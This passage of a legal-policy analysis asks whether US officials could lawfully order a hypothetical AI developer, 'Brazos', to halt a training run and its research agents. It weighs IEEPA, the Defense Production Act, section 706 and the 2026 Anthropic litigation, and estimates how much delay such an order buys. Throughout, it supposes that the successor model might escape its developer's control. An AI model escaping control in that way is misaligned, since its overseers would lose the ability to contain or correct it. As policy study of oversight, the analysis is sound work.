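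The rules on weapons of mass destruction might give the government a broader power. According to Just Security, Commerce can require a license for any activity that may involve developing such weapons, and officials could argue that this includes training a model capable of designing a pathogen. But it is still an export license, and Commerce has used this power against sales to foreign buyers who might build weapons. Applying it to an American company that sells nothing would turn it into a general requirement to get a license for research.

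Anthropic also warned about releases, predicting that at worst, applying the government's standard to every developer would essentially halt all new model deployments. A company under such a rule would lose most of its revenue from new models, and might eventually stop training them because it couldn't sell them. But Brazos is using its agents to improve the successor, so it would have a reason to keep training even with no customers.

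### A law for making companies produce

Four months before the June letter, the Pentagon threatened to use the Defense Production Act against Anthropic, whose terms barred the military from using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans and for lethal autonomous warfare. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes a February 24 meeting at which Secretary of Defense Pete Hegseth gave the company until 5:00 p.m. on February 27 to accept "all lawful uses". If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk or might use the act to compel it to provide Claude without the restrictions. Anthropic refused, and Hegseth chose the designation.

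The government threatened to use the Defense Production Act, whose main powers let the president move government orders to the front of the queue, require companies to accept contracts, and allocate materials, services and facilities (Rozenshtein, 2026, *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic*). Lawyers disagree about whether the government can force a company to make something it doesn't already sell. Rozenshtein thought an order to provide Claude on different terms would be easier to defend than an order to retrain it, because a retrained Claude looks like a new product.

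All of these powers concern getting something made or delivered, but they can also stop some production, because rationing always leaves someone without. During the Korean War the government used the act to divide aluminum and copper between military and civilian manufacturers, and a manufacturer that got no copper had to stop making whatever needed it. A president could try the same thing with Brazos's computing power. The government might place an order so large that it used every chip in the cluster, or allocate the cluster to defense work for the next six months. The act's broad wording lets the president allocate facilities "in such manner, upon such conditions, and to such extent" as national defense requires.

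This is cleverer than most ways of stretching a law to stop a training run, but it has problems. Presidents have barely used the allocation power since the 1950s, and they used it to move scarce supplies to where the country needed them more. The officials in this example don't need Brazos's chips and would be inventing work for them. If they left the chips idle, it would be hard to call that an allocation. Judges who apply the major questions doctrine would probably ask why Congress had hidden a power to stop research in a law about making things.

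The act may be more useful for finding out what Brazos is doing. It separately allows the president to gather information, and President Biden used that power in 2023 to make AI companies report on their training runs and safety tests. His order is no longer in force, but a new one could require Brazos to disclose its research agents. A president would first have to check that Congress had not let the act expire, since the extension in effect when Hegseth made his threat ran only through September 2026.

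### The supply-chain designation

On February 27, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth then announced that no company doing business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity" with Anthropic. On March 3, he formally designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk. Within days, the Pentagon gave its staff 180 days to remove Claude from their systems.

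A designation is a decision about what the government buys. Brazos would lose any military business it had, but it wouldn't have to stop anything. Hegseth's announcement went much further. Amazon rents chips to Anthropic and also sells cloud services to the military, so obeying the announcement literally would have required it to stop renting Anthropic those chips. No other government action against Anthropic in 2026 came as close to an order that could stop a training run.

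On August 27, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled for Anthropic on nearly all its claims. The court found that the law Hegseth had cited, 10 U.S.C. § 3252, did not authorize a ban on all business with military contractors. That law concerns the risk that an "adversary" will sabotage or subvert a national security system. The government's case against Anthropic rested on a four-page memo, and nobody disputed that the company could not reach or switch off a model once the military had it. The judge concluded that officials had punished Anthropic for criticizing them, in violation of the First Amendment, and had given it no chance to respond beforehand. Their earlier threat to use the Defense Production Act counted against them, because they had treated Anthropic as essential to national security a few days before calling it a danger.

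The Pentagon had also designated Anthropic under a broader law, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, and has had more success in court with that designation. In April the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend it while the case went on, and on September 25 the court upheld it by two votes to one. The 2018 law covers the risk that "any person" will manipulate a product to deny its use. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), Judge Gregory Katsas held for the majority that this requires no bad motive, and that the law applied because Anthropic shapes how each new version of Claude behaves. He also found that the Pentagon had acted because Anthropic refused a contract term, not because of its views on regulating AI. Judge Karen Henderson dissented, arguing that "manipulate" implied deception because it appears in the law beside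 words like "sabotage", and that Congress had not meant to cover a contractor who openly enforces its own terms.

The two courts did not quite contradict each other about the statutes, and the D.C. Circuit said it had "no quarrel" with the California court's reading of the narrower law. But they disagreed about why the government acted, which will matter to any developer that has argued with an administration before receiving an order from it. On October 13, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) thinks the full court will probably agree to, because it has reversed panels that sided with the executive in three major cases since 2018. The request was still pending on November 20.

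## How would a court challenge to a halt order go?

Brazos would probably fail to get a halt order lifted on the first night. If the order covered the company's whole training run, Brazos would have a good chance of winning a preliminary injunction within weeks, though a higher court might keep the halt order in force during the government's appeal. Brazos would mainly argue that no statute authorizes the order. The government would answer that judges shouldn't risk a danger they can't assess.

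### The first night

Suppose officials order Brazos under IEEPA at 9 p.m. to stop the training run and the research agents. The company has to decide whether to obey while its lawyers write the complaint. Because the order comes from the executive branch and not a court, Brazos could argue, if it were later prosecuted for defying the order, that the order was unlawful from the start. But its executives would risk up to 20 years in prison if that argument failed, and a judge would be less inclined to help a company that had ignored the order.

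Disobedience is riskier still if the government first gets a judge to order the shutdown. In *Walker v. City of Birmingham* (1967), the Supreme Court upheld the contempt convictions of civil rights marchers who had ignored an injunction, and ruled that they could not defend themselves by arguing that it was invalid. Officials who expected Brazos to resist might therefore seek a court order first.

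Brazos can clearly sue, because the order names it and stops its work. A customer that lost service could sue too, as Legion LegalTech did in June. Investors would have a weaker claim, since courts usually leave it to a company to sue over its own injuries. The defendants would be the officials who enforce the order, such as the secretary of the treasury.

The company could generally sue where it is based, where the events took place or where the officials work, so it could choose between Texas and Washington. Texas looks better for the company because judges there have to follow the Tornado Cash decision, which requires them to find the best reading of IEEPA themselves. In Washington, the charity cases would help the government.

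Challengers who sue in the wrong court can win the legal argument and still have their case dismissed. In the tariff litigation, two small businesses won an injunction from a trial judge in Washington. The Supreme Court agreed with them about IEEPA but ordered their case dismissed for lack of jurisdiction. The government had argued that such suits belonged in the Court of International Trade. That court's exclusive jurisdiction covers tariff laws, so a challenge to a halt order would go to an ordinary federal district court.

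Brazos would first ask for a temporary restraining order, which usually lasts up to 14 days and keeps things as they are until the judge can hold a hearing. The judge might have only the complaint and a phone call with government lawyers to rely on. Most judges would probably leave the halt order in force for a few days, because Brazos could restart its run from the last checkpoint but nobody could recall a model that had escaped. The exception would be a plainly defective order, such as one that cited only the NEA. Judges might also grant something smaller, such as a ban on officials copying or deleting the weights.

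### The test for a preliminary injunction

To suspend the order for the rest of the case, Brazos would need a preliminary injunction. Under *Winter v. Natural Resources Defense Council*, a 2008 Supreme Court decision, it would have to show four things:

- It is likely to win the case.
- It is likely to suffer irreparable harm without an injunction.
- The balance of hardships favors it.
- An injunction is in the public interest.

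Irreparable harm means harm that a later payment can't repair. The government would say that idle chips have a known cost. Brazos would reply that it is losing researchers, customers and its lead over rivals. Anthropic made a similar showing in its suit against the Pentagon. The *Anthropic vs. DoW preliminary injunction ruling*, from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, found that the government's measures would "cripple" the company. A two-week pause in one training run would hurt Brazos much less than that, but its case for irreparable harm would get stronger as the halt went on.

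The government's case is strongest on the hardships and the public interest. In *Winter*, the Supreme Court lifted limits on the Navy's use of sonar, which can harm whales, largely because it trusted officers' judgment about the training they needed. A judge might similarly trust officials who said that restarting the cluster could be catastrophic. But judges also tend to say that the public has no interest in unlawful government action, so a judge who was convinced that no statute covered the order would more readily find that the challenger met the rest of the test.

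### The steel seizure

The leading case on presidential orders that no statute authorizes is the Supreme Court's *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* (1952). During the Korean War, the steelworkers' union called a nationwide strike for 12:01 a.m. on April 9, 1952. A few hours before it was due to start, President Truman ordered his secretary of commerce, Charles Sawyer, to take over most of the country's steel mills and keep them running. Sawyer told the companies' presidents to stay on and manage the mills for the government. Truman reported the seizure to Congress the next morning and wrote again 12 days later, but Congress took no action.

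The companies obeyed under protest and sued Sawyer. A trial judge granted a preliminary injunction on April 30, and an appeals court suspended it the same day. The Supreme Court took the case on May 3, heard it on May 12 and ruled against Truman by six to three on June 2.

Justice Black's majority opinion, which FindLaw reproduces, held that the president's power had to come from an act of Congress or from the Constitution. Two statutes did allow the government to take property, but Truman had not met their conditions, and his lawyers called one statute's procedure too cumbersome for the crisis. When Congress wrote a major labor law in 1947, it rejected an amendment that would have allowed such seizures. Truman could not rely on his position as commander in chief either, because Black thought that deciding whether to seize property to prevent a strike was a job for lawmakers.

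Truman's lawyers had also argued that the companies didn't need an injunction because they could seek compensation later. Black was doubtful, since earlier cases made it unclear whether owners could recover anything for a seizure officials had no authority to make. Brazos could cite the same doubt to show irreparable harm.

The steel case is a serious problem for a president who relies on the size of the danger alone. Justice Black did not dispute that the country needed steel, but he still found that Truman had no power to seize the mills. The government's best answer is that a strike is a poor comparison for a model about to escape. Justice Burton, who voted against Truman, left open what a president might do about an imminent invasion or attack. That might support an overnight shutdown, but it would be much harder to use it to justify a halt of several months, during which Congress would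 have time to act.

### Jackson's three categories

Courts now rely more on Justice Jackson's separate opinion than on Black's. Jackson sorted presidential actions by their relation to what Congress has done.

A president who acts with authorization from Congress, express or implied, has the most power, and the action has "the strongest of presumptions" in its favor. If Congress has neither granted nor denied the power, the president is in a "zone of twilight", where Jackson expected the outcome to depend more on events than on legal theory. A president who acts against the will of Congress is at the "lowest ebb" and can win only if Congress has no say over the subject. Jackson put the steel seizure in this last category because Congress had set three policies by statute and Truman had followed none. Two let the government take property to supply its own needs. The third, in the 1947 labor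 law, dealt with strikes that threatened the wider economy but did not authorize seizures.

An order that cited only the National Emergencies Act (NEA) would probably also be at the lowest ebb. In 1977, Congress deliberately took away the president's peacetime power over purely domestic transactions, and the NEA requires the president to name the statute that supplies an emergency power. The government could still argue for the twilight zone, because no statute mentions halting AI.

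The president's authority to issue an order under IEEPA depends on the facts. If a foreign state were trying to steal the successor and the order stopped Brazos from using chips it leased from a foreign owner, the president would be acting with Congress's authorization. If the order shut down Brazos's own chips because of an engineering failure, the president's power would be at its lowest ebb, since IEEPA forbids using its powers for anything other than dealing with a foreign threat. A judge could uphold an order for the leased chips and block the same order for Brazos's own chips.

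Section 706 would authorize closing Brazos's fiber link if the president had first proclaimed a threat of war. An ordinary emergency would not be enough, because Congress left ordinary emergencies out of the power over wires. An order covering the chips is the hardest to classify. Section 706 deals with communications and doesn't mention computing, which suggests that the order would fall in the twilight zone. But a president acting there has to rely on independent constitutional power, and in the steel case the Court found very little of that power over private property at home.

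Brazos would also point out that Congress has not passed Senator Sanders's bill to pause advanced AI, or any other bill to halt it. This is weaker evidence of Congress's intent than the 1947 vote, when Congress rejected seizure and enacted a different procedure for the same kind of dispute. A bill may never get a vote because members oppose it, are busy or think existing law is enough. If Congress passed an AI law with its own emergency procedure and voted down a halt power in the process, Brazos would be in nearly the same position as the steel companies.

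The failed bills don't help the government much either. At most, Congress's inaction leaves the president in Jackson's twilight zone, but it doesn't authorize the order. Jackson did warn Congress that "only Congress itself can prevent power from slipping through its fingers", but he was describing politics, and he still voted against Truman.

### Secret evidence and the Iranian assets

The government's best argument is that judges know little about national security and should defer to officials who know more. Since 2001, IEEPA has allowed officials to show classified evidence to the judge alone. If that evidence were an intelligence report on a planned theft, Brazos's lawyers couldn't rebut it because they couldn't read it. Appeals courts disagree about how much the company should be told. The Ninth Circuit wants the government to give some sense of the secret material, for example in an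 unclassified summary, while the D.C. Circuit has been less demanding. Section 706 has no rule on secret evidence, but a judge might accept such evidence anyway.

Secrecy would help the government less if it ordered the halt because it feared an accident, since most of the evidence would be Brazos's own test results and logs, which its engineers understand better than any official does. Classified evidence also can't prove that a foreign shareholder has a legal interest in the weights, even if it can prove that spies want them.

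Besides asking for deference, the government would cite *Dames & Moore v. Regan* (1981), its most favorable IEEPA precedent. After Iranians took American diplomats hostage in 1979, President Carter froze the Iranian government's property in the United States. Dames & Moore, an American company, said Iran's atomic energy agency owed it about $3.4 million and obtained court orders that tied up Iranian assets to secure the debt. To free the hostages in January 1981, Carter agreed to cancel such orders, return the assets and send the claims to an international tribunal. President Reagan then suspended the claims in American courts.

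The Supreme Court upheld all of these actions, but only some of them under IEEPA. The statute let Carter cancel the court orders and transfer the assets, because both steps dealt with Iranian property. It did not let Reagan suspend the lawsuits, because suing someone is not a transaction in their property. The justices upheld the suspension because presidents had long settled Americans' claims against foreign governments, at least ten times since 1952, and Congress had gone along with it. They also treated Jackson's categories as points on a spectrum. Congress can't foresee every crisis, they wrote, so its failure to grant a specific power doesn't imply disapproval, especially in foreign policy and national security.

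That last passage helps the government if the order falls in the twilight zone, but the rest of the decision helps it less. There is no history of presidents halting domestic research that Congress could have accepted, and the assets in that case were undeniably foreign. The part about lawsuits even helps Brazos, because the Court refused to extend IEEPA to something merely connected with foreign property. The justices said in 1981 that they were laying down no general guidelines, and the Supreme Court called the decision "exceedingly narrow" in the 2026 tariff case.

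### A hearing, compensation and retaliation

Brazos could also argue that the government gave it no warning or chance to respond. Its best precedent is the D.C. Circuit's *Ralls Corp. v. Committee on Foreign Investment* (2014). Ralls was an American company with Chinese owners that bought four wind farm projects in Oregon, near a Navy site. A government committee that reviews foreign investments restricted Ralls's access to the land, and the president then ordered Ralls to sell the projects. The law barred courts from reviewing the president's decision, but as the law firm Wiley Rein explains, the judges held that Ralls could still challenge the process that led to it. They ruled that the government had to show Ralls the unclassified evidence and let it respond.

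The D.C. Circuit did not require the president to reveal his thinking on sensitive security questions, and it accepted that the committee could hold the hearing for him. The government could take the same approach with Brazos by giving it the unclassified reasons along with the order and holding a hearing a few days later. Judges have allowed delayed hearings in emergencies, so this would remove most of the objection.

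Even if officials skipped these steps, the order might survive. Ralls won the right to a fair procedure but did not win back its wind farms. In another case, available on FindLaw, the D.C. Circuit described its earlier ruling that the government had violated the due process rights of two linked organizations when it designated them as terrorist groups. The court had left the designations in place and told the government to hear the groups' side.

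The Fifth Amendment also requires the government to pay just compensation when it takes private property. Brazos would lose a lot of money during a halt, but that might not make the halt a taking. In 2002 the Supreme Court held that a 32-month freeze on building near Lake Tahoe was not automatically a taking. Even if the halt were a taking, the usual remedy is payment, which comes later and from a different court. In *Dames & Moore*, the justices let the government's orders stand and left the company free to seek compensation. Arguing that the order was unauthorized could also weaken Brazos's claim for payment.

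Finally, Brazos could argue that officials were punishing it for its opinions. This argument worked for Anthropic in California, where officials had attacked the company in public posts and complained in Pentagon records of its "hostile manner through the press". An order against a company with no such history would be much harder to challenge on this ground. If Brazos had criticized the administration, the lawyers drafting the order should make sure that everyone involved, including the president, talked only about the danger.

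### Which grounds are most likely to defeat the order

The ranking below assumes either an IEEPA order that stops the training run and the agents or a section 706 order that closes the whole data center. It also assumes that Brazos has had no public quarrel with the administration.

| Ground | Rank under IEEPA | Rank under section 706 |
|---|---|---|
| No statutory authority | 1 | 1 |
| No notice or hearing | 2 | 3 |
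| Retaliation for speech | 3 | 4 |
| Direct restriction of speech or information | 4 | 2 |
| Taking without compensation | 5 | 5 |

Under both laws, Brazos's first argument would be that the government lacked authority to issue the order. Judges interpret statutes for themselves, and a win on this ground would end the order rather than just require a better procedure. Brazos would probably win this argument under IEEPA unless officials had limited the order to foreign-owned equipment and had evidence of a foreign threat. Its chances would be even better under section 706, where the government would need a proclaimed threat of war and would have to persuade a judge that training chips are a communication facility.

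The speech defenses rank higher under section 706 than under IEEPA because closing the data center would cut off customers, while the IEEPA order would leave the public service running. If the president had proclaimed a threat of war and closed only the fiber link, Brazos would lose most of its argument about authority, and speech would become its strongest defense. The notice defense drops to third because judges would probably be more patient about a delayed hearing when war threatened.

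Retaliation is the least predictable ground for a challenge. It could rank second under either law for a company that had publicly fought the administration, and it could defeat an order that a statute otherwise allowed. Compensation ranks last because winning it would almost never let the company restart its chips.

### Appeal and stay

If the judge in Texas granted Brazos a preliminary injunction, the government would appeal to the Fifth Circuit and ask for a stay, which would keep the halt in force during the appeal. The test for a stay resembles the one for an injunction, but now the government has to meet it. The government must show that it has a strong legal case and would likely suffer irreparable harm without a stay. The court also considers the public interest and the harm a stay would cause Brazos.

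The stay could matter more to the government than the injunction. If the Fifth Circuit refused a stay, Brazos could restart the run and might finish the successor before any higher court decided the case, in which case a government victory would come too late. Appeals judges would know this, and many would grant at least a short stay while they read the filings. Trial judges sometimes grant one themselves. In the Anthropic case, the judge delayed her injunction by seven days so that the government could seek an emergency appeal, according to Chambers' *The Department's War with Anthropic*.

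Brazos's best response would be to offer conditions, such as keeping the research agents off or letting inspectors watch the run, in return for permission to continue. A judge who distrusted both sides might find that attractive, although inspectors can't yet reliably tell from a running cluster whether the work is safe.

Whoever lost in the Fifth Circuit could go to the Supreme Court, which can also take a case before an appeals court has decided it. The Court did so in the steel and tariff cases and in *Dames & Moore*. In *Dames & Moore*, the United States had promised to transfer the Iranian assets by July 19, 1981, and the justices heard the case on June 24. They might move as quickly in the Brazos case.

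The government might try to avoid a ruling by withdrawing the order. Courts normally dismiss a case once there is nothing left to decide, but they make an exception for short-lived actions that are likely to recur. The D.C. Circuit applied that exception to an order the committee had issued against Ralls, which lasted only 57 days. Brazos would have to show a reasonable expectation that officials would halt it again, which should be easy if it still planned to train the successor.

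### Whether other companies would benefit

A victory for Brazos would not automatically free other developers. In *Trump v. CASA, Inc.* (2025), the Supreme Court ruled six to three that judges probably lack the power to block an order for everyone in the country, as trial judges had done with President Trump's order on birthright citizenship. An injunction can give the plaintiffs complete relief, but it can benefit others only incidentally, as when a judge makes someone turn down loud music and the other neighbors also get some quiet.

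This would make little difference if the order named only Brazos. Complete relief would also give Brazos's suppliers some protection, because an injunction would be of little use to the company if officials could still order its cloud provider to stop serving it. But it would matter a lot if the president halted every developer above a certain size. The other developers would have to file their own suits, and the government could usually reargue the points it had lost to Brazos.

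Just Security has argued that *CASA* may have less practical effect than many people expect, partly because plaintiffs can bring class actions. Class actions would suit customers better than developers. A class has to be so large that joining everyone in one suit is impractical, and the handful of companies that train the most advanced models could sue together.

The order's form could also matter, because one lawsuit might cancel a general halt for the whole industry if Treasury or Commerce issued it as a rule, while a halt signed by the president would be harder to cancel all at once. The Administrative Procedure Act, which governs most challenges to federal agencies, doesn't cover the president's own actions. The Supreme Court left open whether judges can still use the act to cancel an agency's action for everyone.

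## Is a legally doubtful order worth issuing for the time it buys?

A legally doubtful order can be worth issuing, but only if officials know what they will do with the time. Companies usually obey a government order while they challenge it, so even an order that judges will probably strike down could stop Brazos's work for two weeks to four months. But pausing one company may delay dangerous AI by much less than the length of the pause, so most of the order's value depends on what officials do during it.

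### Why companies obey first

Defying an IEEPA order would gain Brazos a few weeks of work if it later won in court, but its executives could go to prison if it lost. If it obeys in good faith, its customers cannot sue it for doing so. Most lawyers would therefore tell Brazos to obey immediately and then sue, even if they expected to win.

The steel companies did this in 1952. In June 2026 Anthropic disputed the government's evidence but obeyed without suing at all.

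A company has these reasons to obey whether or not the order is lawful. An official could probably halt work at Brazos for two weeks by signing an order and credibly threatening prosecution.

### How long contested orders held

The table counts the days from each order to its end, or zero if the order never took effect.

| Order | Issued | First adverse ruling | Stay | End | Days it held |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
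| Steel seizure | April 8, 1952 | April 30, 1952 | Yes, the same day | June 2, 1952, Supreme Court | 55 |
| TikTok ban | August 6, 2020 | September 27, 2020 | No | June 2021, revoked | 0 |
| WeChat ban | August 6, 2020 | September 19, 2020 | No, an appeals court refused | June 2021, revoked | 0 |
| COVID-19 eviction moratorium | August 3, 2021 | May 5, 2021, against an earlier version | Yes, from May | August 26, 2021, Supreme Court | 23 |
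| IEEPA tariffs over drug trafficking | February 1, 2025 | May 28, 2025 | Yes | February 20, 2026, Supreme Court | 384 |
| IEEPA tariffs over trade deficits | April 2, 2025 | May 28, 2025 | Yes | February 20, 2026, Supreme Court | 324 |
| Letter to Anthropic | June 12, 2026 | None | Not needed | June 30, 2026, withdrawn | 18 |

Most of the time gained in the longest cases came from stays. Truman lost before the trial judge after 22 days, and the appeals court's stay gave him another 33. The drug-trafficking tariffs were 116 days old when the U.S. Court of International Trade ruled against them. They lasted another 268 days because the lower courts paused their rulings until the Supreme Court decided the case, according to the Congressional Research Service.

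The TikTok and WeChat bans failed partly because they took effect slowly. Trump's orders of August 2020 gave the Commerce Department 45 days to say which transactions they covered, and TikTok and a group of WeChat users got to court before anyone had to comply. An order that stopped Brazos's chips tonight would take effect before the company could get to court.

No court ruled against the Anthropic letter, because Anthropic, which had the most at stake, chose to negotiate. Its customer Legion LegalTech sued after 11 days, but Secretary Lutnick ended the dispute a week later by announcing that the controls "are withdrawn", as Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* reports. According to the German broadcaster DW, Lutnick wrote that he had lifted the restrictions after Anthropic made several promises about security. The order therefore lasted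 until officials had an agreement they could accept.

Anthropic's customers probably helped shorten it. Reddie notes that switching the models off may also have served a political purpose, presumably because so many people noticed. Brazos would have less public pressure on its side, because nobody outside the company uses the half-trained successor.

Some orders have lasting effects even if a court later rules against them, because the target has already shut down. By the time a judge ruled on Treasury's freeze of the Ohio charity KindHearts, about three years after it began, the charity had effectively closed. Brazos could recover much faster by reloading its last checkpoint. The government could slow a restart by making the company give up its leased chips, but that would also help Brazos prove irreparable harm, which might bring the injunction sooner.

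A government that loses can also try another law. After the tariff ruling, Trump proclaimed new tariffs under section 122 of the Trade Act of 1974, which allows them for up to 150 days. Government lawyers had earlier told an appeals court that this section had no "obvious application" to an emergency over trade deficits, according to the Congressional Research Service. A president could follow a failed IEEPA order against Brazos with an export-control letter or an order under section 706. Brazos would have to challenge each one, though a judge who had just ruled against the government would probably rule faster the second time.

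### A rough calculation for Brazos

A simple formula gives the time that an order can be expected to buy:

expected delay = chance of compliance × expected days before effective court relief

Relief has to be "effective" because an injunction doesn't help Brazos if a higher court stays it the same day. The expected number of days until effective relief is therefore the days until the first injunction, plus the chance of a stay multiplied by the days a stay would add. The figures below are illustrations, not forecasts.

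| | Low | High |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that Brazos complies | 70% | 95% |
| Days until an injunction | 12 | 30 |
| Chance of a stay | 25% | 75% |
| Days a stay would add | 33 | 120 |
| Expected days before effective relief | 20 | 120 |
| **Expected delay in days** | **14** | **114** |

In the low case, the order covers Brazos's own chips and cites only the risk of an engineering failure. The 33 days come from the steel case. In the high case, officials have evidence of an attempted theft and have limited the order to chips that Brazos leases from a foreign owner. The stay is less than half as long as the one in the tariff case, because judges would probably rule faster when a company could not operate.

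The averages are a poor guide for planning. In the low case, if Brazos complies, the order lasts about 20 days on average, but it has a three-in-four chance of lasting 12 days and a one-in-four chance of lasting 45. Officials who need 20 days to secure the weights would usually run out of time. They should plan for 12 days and not count on a stay.

The formula also treats compliance as all or nothing. Brazos might stop the training run, which inspectors can check at the data center, but quietly leave some of its research agents running. The first figure should therefore be the chance that Brazos stops everything the order covers. If Brazos defies the order, the formula counts no delay, which is a little too pessimistic because the government could ask a judge to enforce the order.

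An order with a weak legal basis will probably buy less time. Brazos is more likely to defy an order that its lawyers expect courts to strike down, and a judge is likely to block it sooner.

### What a pause is worth

Delaying Brazos by two weeks may delay the danger by less than two weeks. In November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, disclosed that the company had voluntarily put off pretraining its next model by at least six weeks. (Pretraining is the long main stage of training.) *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) reports modeling by the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, in which this pause postpones the arrival of dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days.

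The estimate assumes that Anthropic's other research and development continues while the run is delayed. It also comes from a model of how quickly AI will take over AI research, which is very hard to predict. Lifland thinks the true delay is slightly longer.

In the same forecasting model, limits on using new AI models for research cause a longer delay. Amodei has proposed that companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model to develop the next one. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) found that a 60-day wait would postpone superintelligence by about four months, and a 14-day wait by 37 days. The delay can be longer than the wait because the rule applies again to each new model. Gould and Bostock consider even four months disappointing, and explain that the delay is short because research continues with the best model already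 in use, which is only slightly behind the new one.

An order against Brazos falls between these examples. It would stop the research agents as well as the run, so each day of it should achieve more than a day of Anthropic's pause did. But the order would happen only once, whereas the waiting period would apply throughout the years in which AI takes over AI research.

Brazos might also make up some of the lost time. In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) warn that limits on pretraining can create an "overhang" of progress that builds up unused during the slowdown. A company that later escapes the limit can apply this progress all at once and return to something close to its earlier path. Brazos's engineers could likewise spend the halt designing a more efficient run, even with their chips switched off. Larsen and colleagues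 still favor temporary limits, because an overhang does net harm only if the faster progress afterward outweighs the time gained.

The estimate of two to three days is also about dangerous capabilities in general. A pause is worth much more against a specific danger at one company. If officials have good evidence that this successor will escape next week, stopping it for two weeks postpones that escape by two weeks, whatever happens elsewhere.

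The order is worth still more if officials use the time well. Securing the weights is the most realistic use of a short order, because Brazos could disconnect its storage and cut off most employees' access within days. Thorough work takes longer. Amodei wanted at least six weeks to improve both security and alignment (how reliably a model does what its developers intend), and Anthropic was acting voluntarily. In the low case, Brazos would get an injunction in less than a third of that time.

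Inspectors might also have time to examine the system. In the 18 days of the June order, Anthropic trained a new filter and Commerce reassessed the risk that the models would reach the wrong hands. At Brazos, inspectors would need to run the latest checkpoint to test it, so an order banning all use of the weights would need an exception for this testing.

How long Congress would take to pass a law is harder to predict. In 1933 it approved Roosevelt's closure of the banks within three days, but it took about eight months after Enron's collapse to pass the Sarbanes-Oxley Act on corporate accounting. An order that held for 12 days would leave enough time for a law passed as quickly as the one in 1933, but not for one that took as long as Sarbanes-Oxley.

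### What the order could cost

Losing in court can narrow a power for later presidents who need it more. Before the tariff ruling, a government lawyer could have argued that IEEPA's verbs were as broad as they looked. Now the lawyer would have to explain why six justices described them as powers over foreign actors and domestic actors "engaged in foreign commerce". If the president lost a weak case about Brazos's own chips, the opinion might also rule out a much better order about leased ones.

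The government can reduce this risk by withdrawing an order before an appeals court rules. President Biden reduced it when he revoked the app bans, and so did Commerce when it lifted the controls on Anthropic, leaving open whether using a model counts as an export. But withdrawing early gives up the weeks a stay would have added.

An unlawful order can also be expensive. The Supreme Court's tariff opinion did not address refunds, but the Congressional Research Service quotes Justice Kavanaugh's warning that the government might have to return billions of dollars to importers. Importers know what they paid, whereas Brazos would have to prove what the lost weeks were worth. It might collect nothing, because arguing that no law authorized the order can weaken a claim for compensation. Brazos and its investors would then bear the loss instead of the public.

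The loss of voluntary cooperation could be worse for safety. Officials would probably learn of the danger from Brazos's tests, and during a halt they would depend on its staff to tell them where the agents and the copies of the weights were. A developer that expected doubtful orders would have reasons to test less, report less and keep a spare checkpoint out of officials' reach.

Anthropic's reaction in June is mixed evidence on this. The company said the government should be able to block unsafe deployments through a fair and transparent process set by statute, and complained that the order did not follow one. It then promised officials more access than before. Pressure can evidently produce cooperation, at least from a company that already wanted some regulation and whose main product was offline.

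Meanwhile, rivals would keep working. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei as writing that the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than six to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. In the high case, Brazos would lose nearly four months, which could easily put another, perhaps less careful, developer in front. In *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, Leicht (2026) considers it a blunder to halt AI progress and resume it later in a worse position.

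*Against strawmanning unilateral pauses* (Irving, 2026) defends a voluntary pause that avoids much of this problem. The company resumes training if others do not pause in response, and in the meantime its researchers move to alignment and product work. Officials could build the same features into an order by giving it an expiry date and letting Brazos's staff continue safety research. However, rivals have less reason to follow a company that the government forced to stop than one that stopped voluntarily.

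The president could instead halt every leading American developer at once. That would stop domestic rivals but not Chinese developers. It would also create several well-funded plaintiffs and give them a much stronger argument that Congress never granted such a power. Lifland wants an early American pause partly to show China that the United States is serious about negotiating a slowdown. An order that American judges were likely to block within weeks would be a weak signal, because Chinese officials could follow the case too.

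### Orders that officials believe are unlawful

Presidents often sign orders that might lose in court, which is proper if they have a reasonable argument. It is different if a president believes an order is unlawful and signs it to gain the weeks before a judge can act. Such an order works because company executives are afraid of prison, even though they have no legal duty to obey. The same method would work for other purposes, such as closing a newspaper for the two weeks before an election.

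Federal court rules bar government lawyers from defending an order unless they have a nonfrivolous argument for it. An IEEPA order that cited an attempted theft of Brazos's weights would easily meet this standard, while an order that cited only the National Emergencies Act probably would not. But an argument can be nonfrivolous and still very likely to lose, so the rule leaves most of the ethical question to the president.

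Readers of the AI Futures Project's blog argued about this after the group wrote that the government could already require companies to slow down. One reader objected that no law allows it and the plan depended on abandoning 250 years of constitutional government. Another asked what officials would do if they concluded that a company was building an uncontrollable weapon of mass destruction, and doubted that the lack of a statute would stop them.

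The second reader's argument is a version of the plea of necessity. President Lincoln made it to Congress in July 1861, after he had suspended habeas corpus on his own authority during the Civil War. He asked whether he should let every other law go unenforced to avoid breaking one. Applied to Brazos, the argument is that a court can end an unlawful halt within weeks but nobody can retrieve a model that has escaped, so if officials are right about the danger, an unlawful halt is the smaller harm.

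Roosevelt's bank closure is the most encouraging precedent. He had very weak legal authority, but his first order closed the banks for only four days, and Congress had approved it by the time he extended the closure. Truman's steel seizure is less encouraging. He also told Congress what he had done, but Congress did nothing. After the Supreme Court ended the seizure, the steelworkers went on strike for about seven weeks. The strike was costly, but it did not cause the military disaster that officials had predicted.

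A president who pleads necessity may therefore be wrong about the danger, and is poorly placed to tell during a crisis. The plea is most convincing when officials have evidence they can show to a judge and to congressional leaders, and when the harm could become irreversible before the courts or Congress can act. Officials should also admit that the law is doubtful, ask Congress for authority the same day, and obey the first court ruling that takes effect against them. A plan to keep Brazos closed for four months by moving from one weak statute to the next would fail most of these conditions.

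Necessity might excuse the president for signing the order, but it would not make the order lawful. Brazos would still have the right to challenge it the next morning, and a judge who was convinced of the danger could rule for the company.

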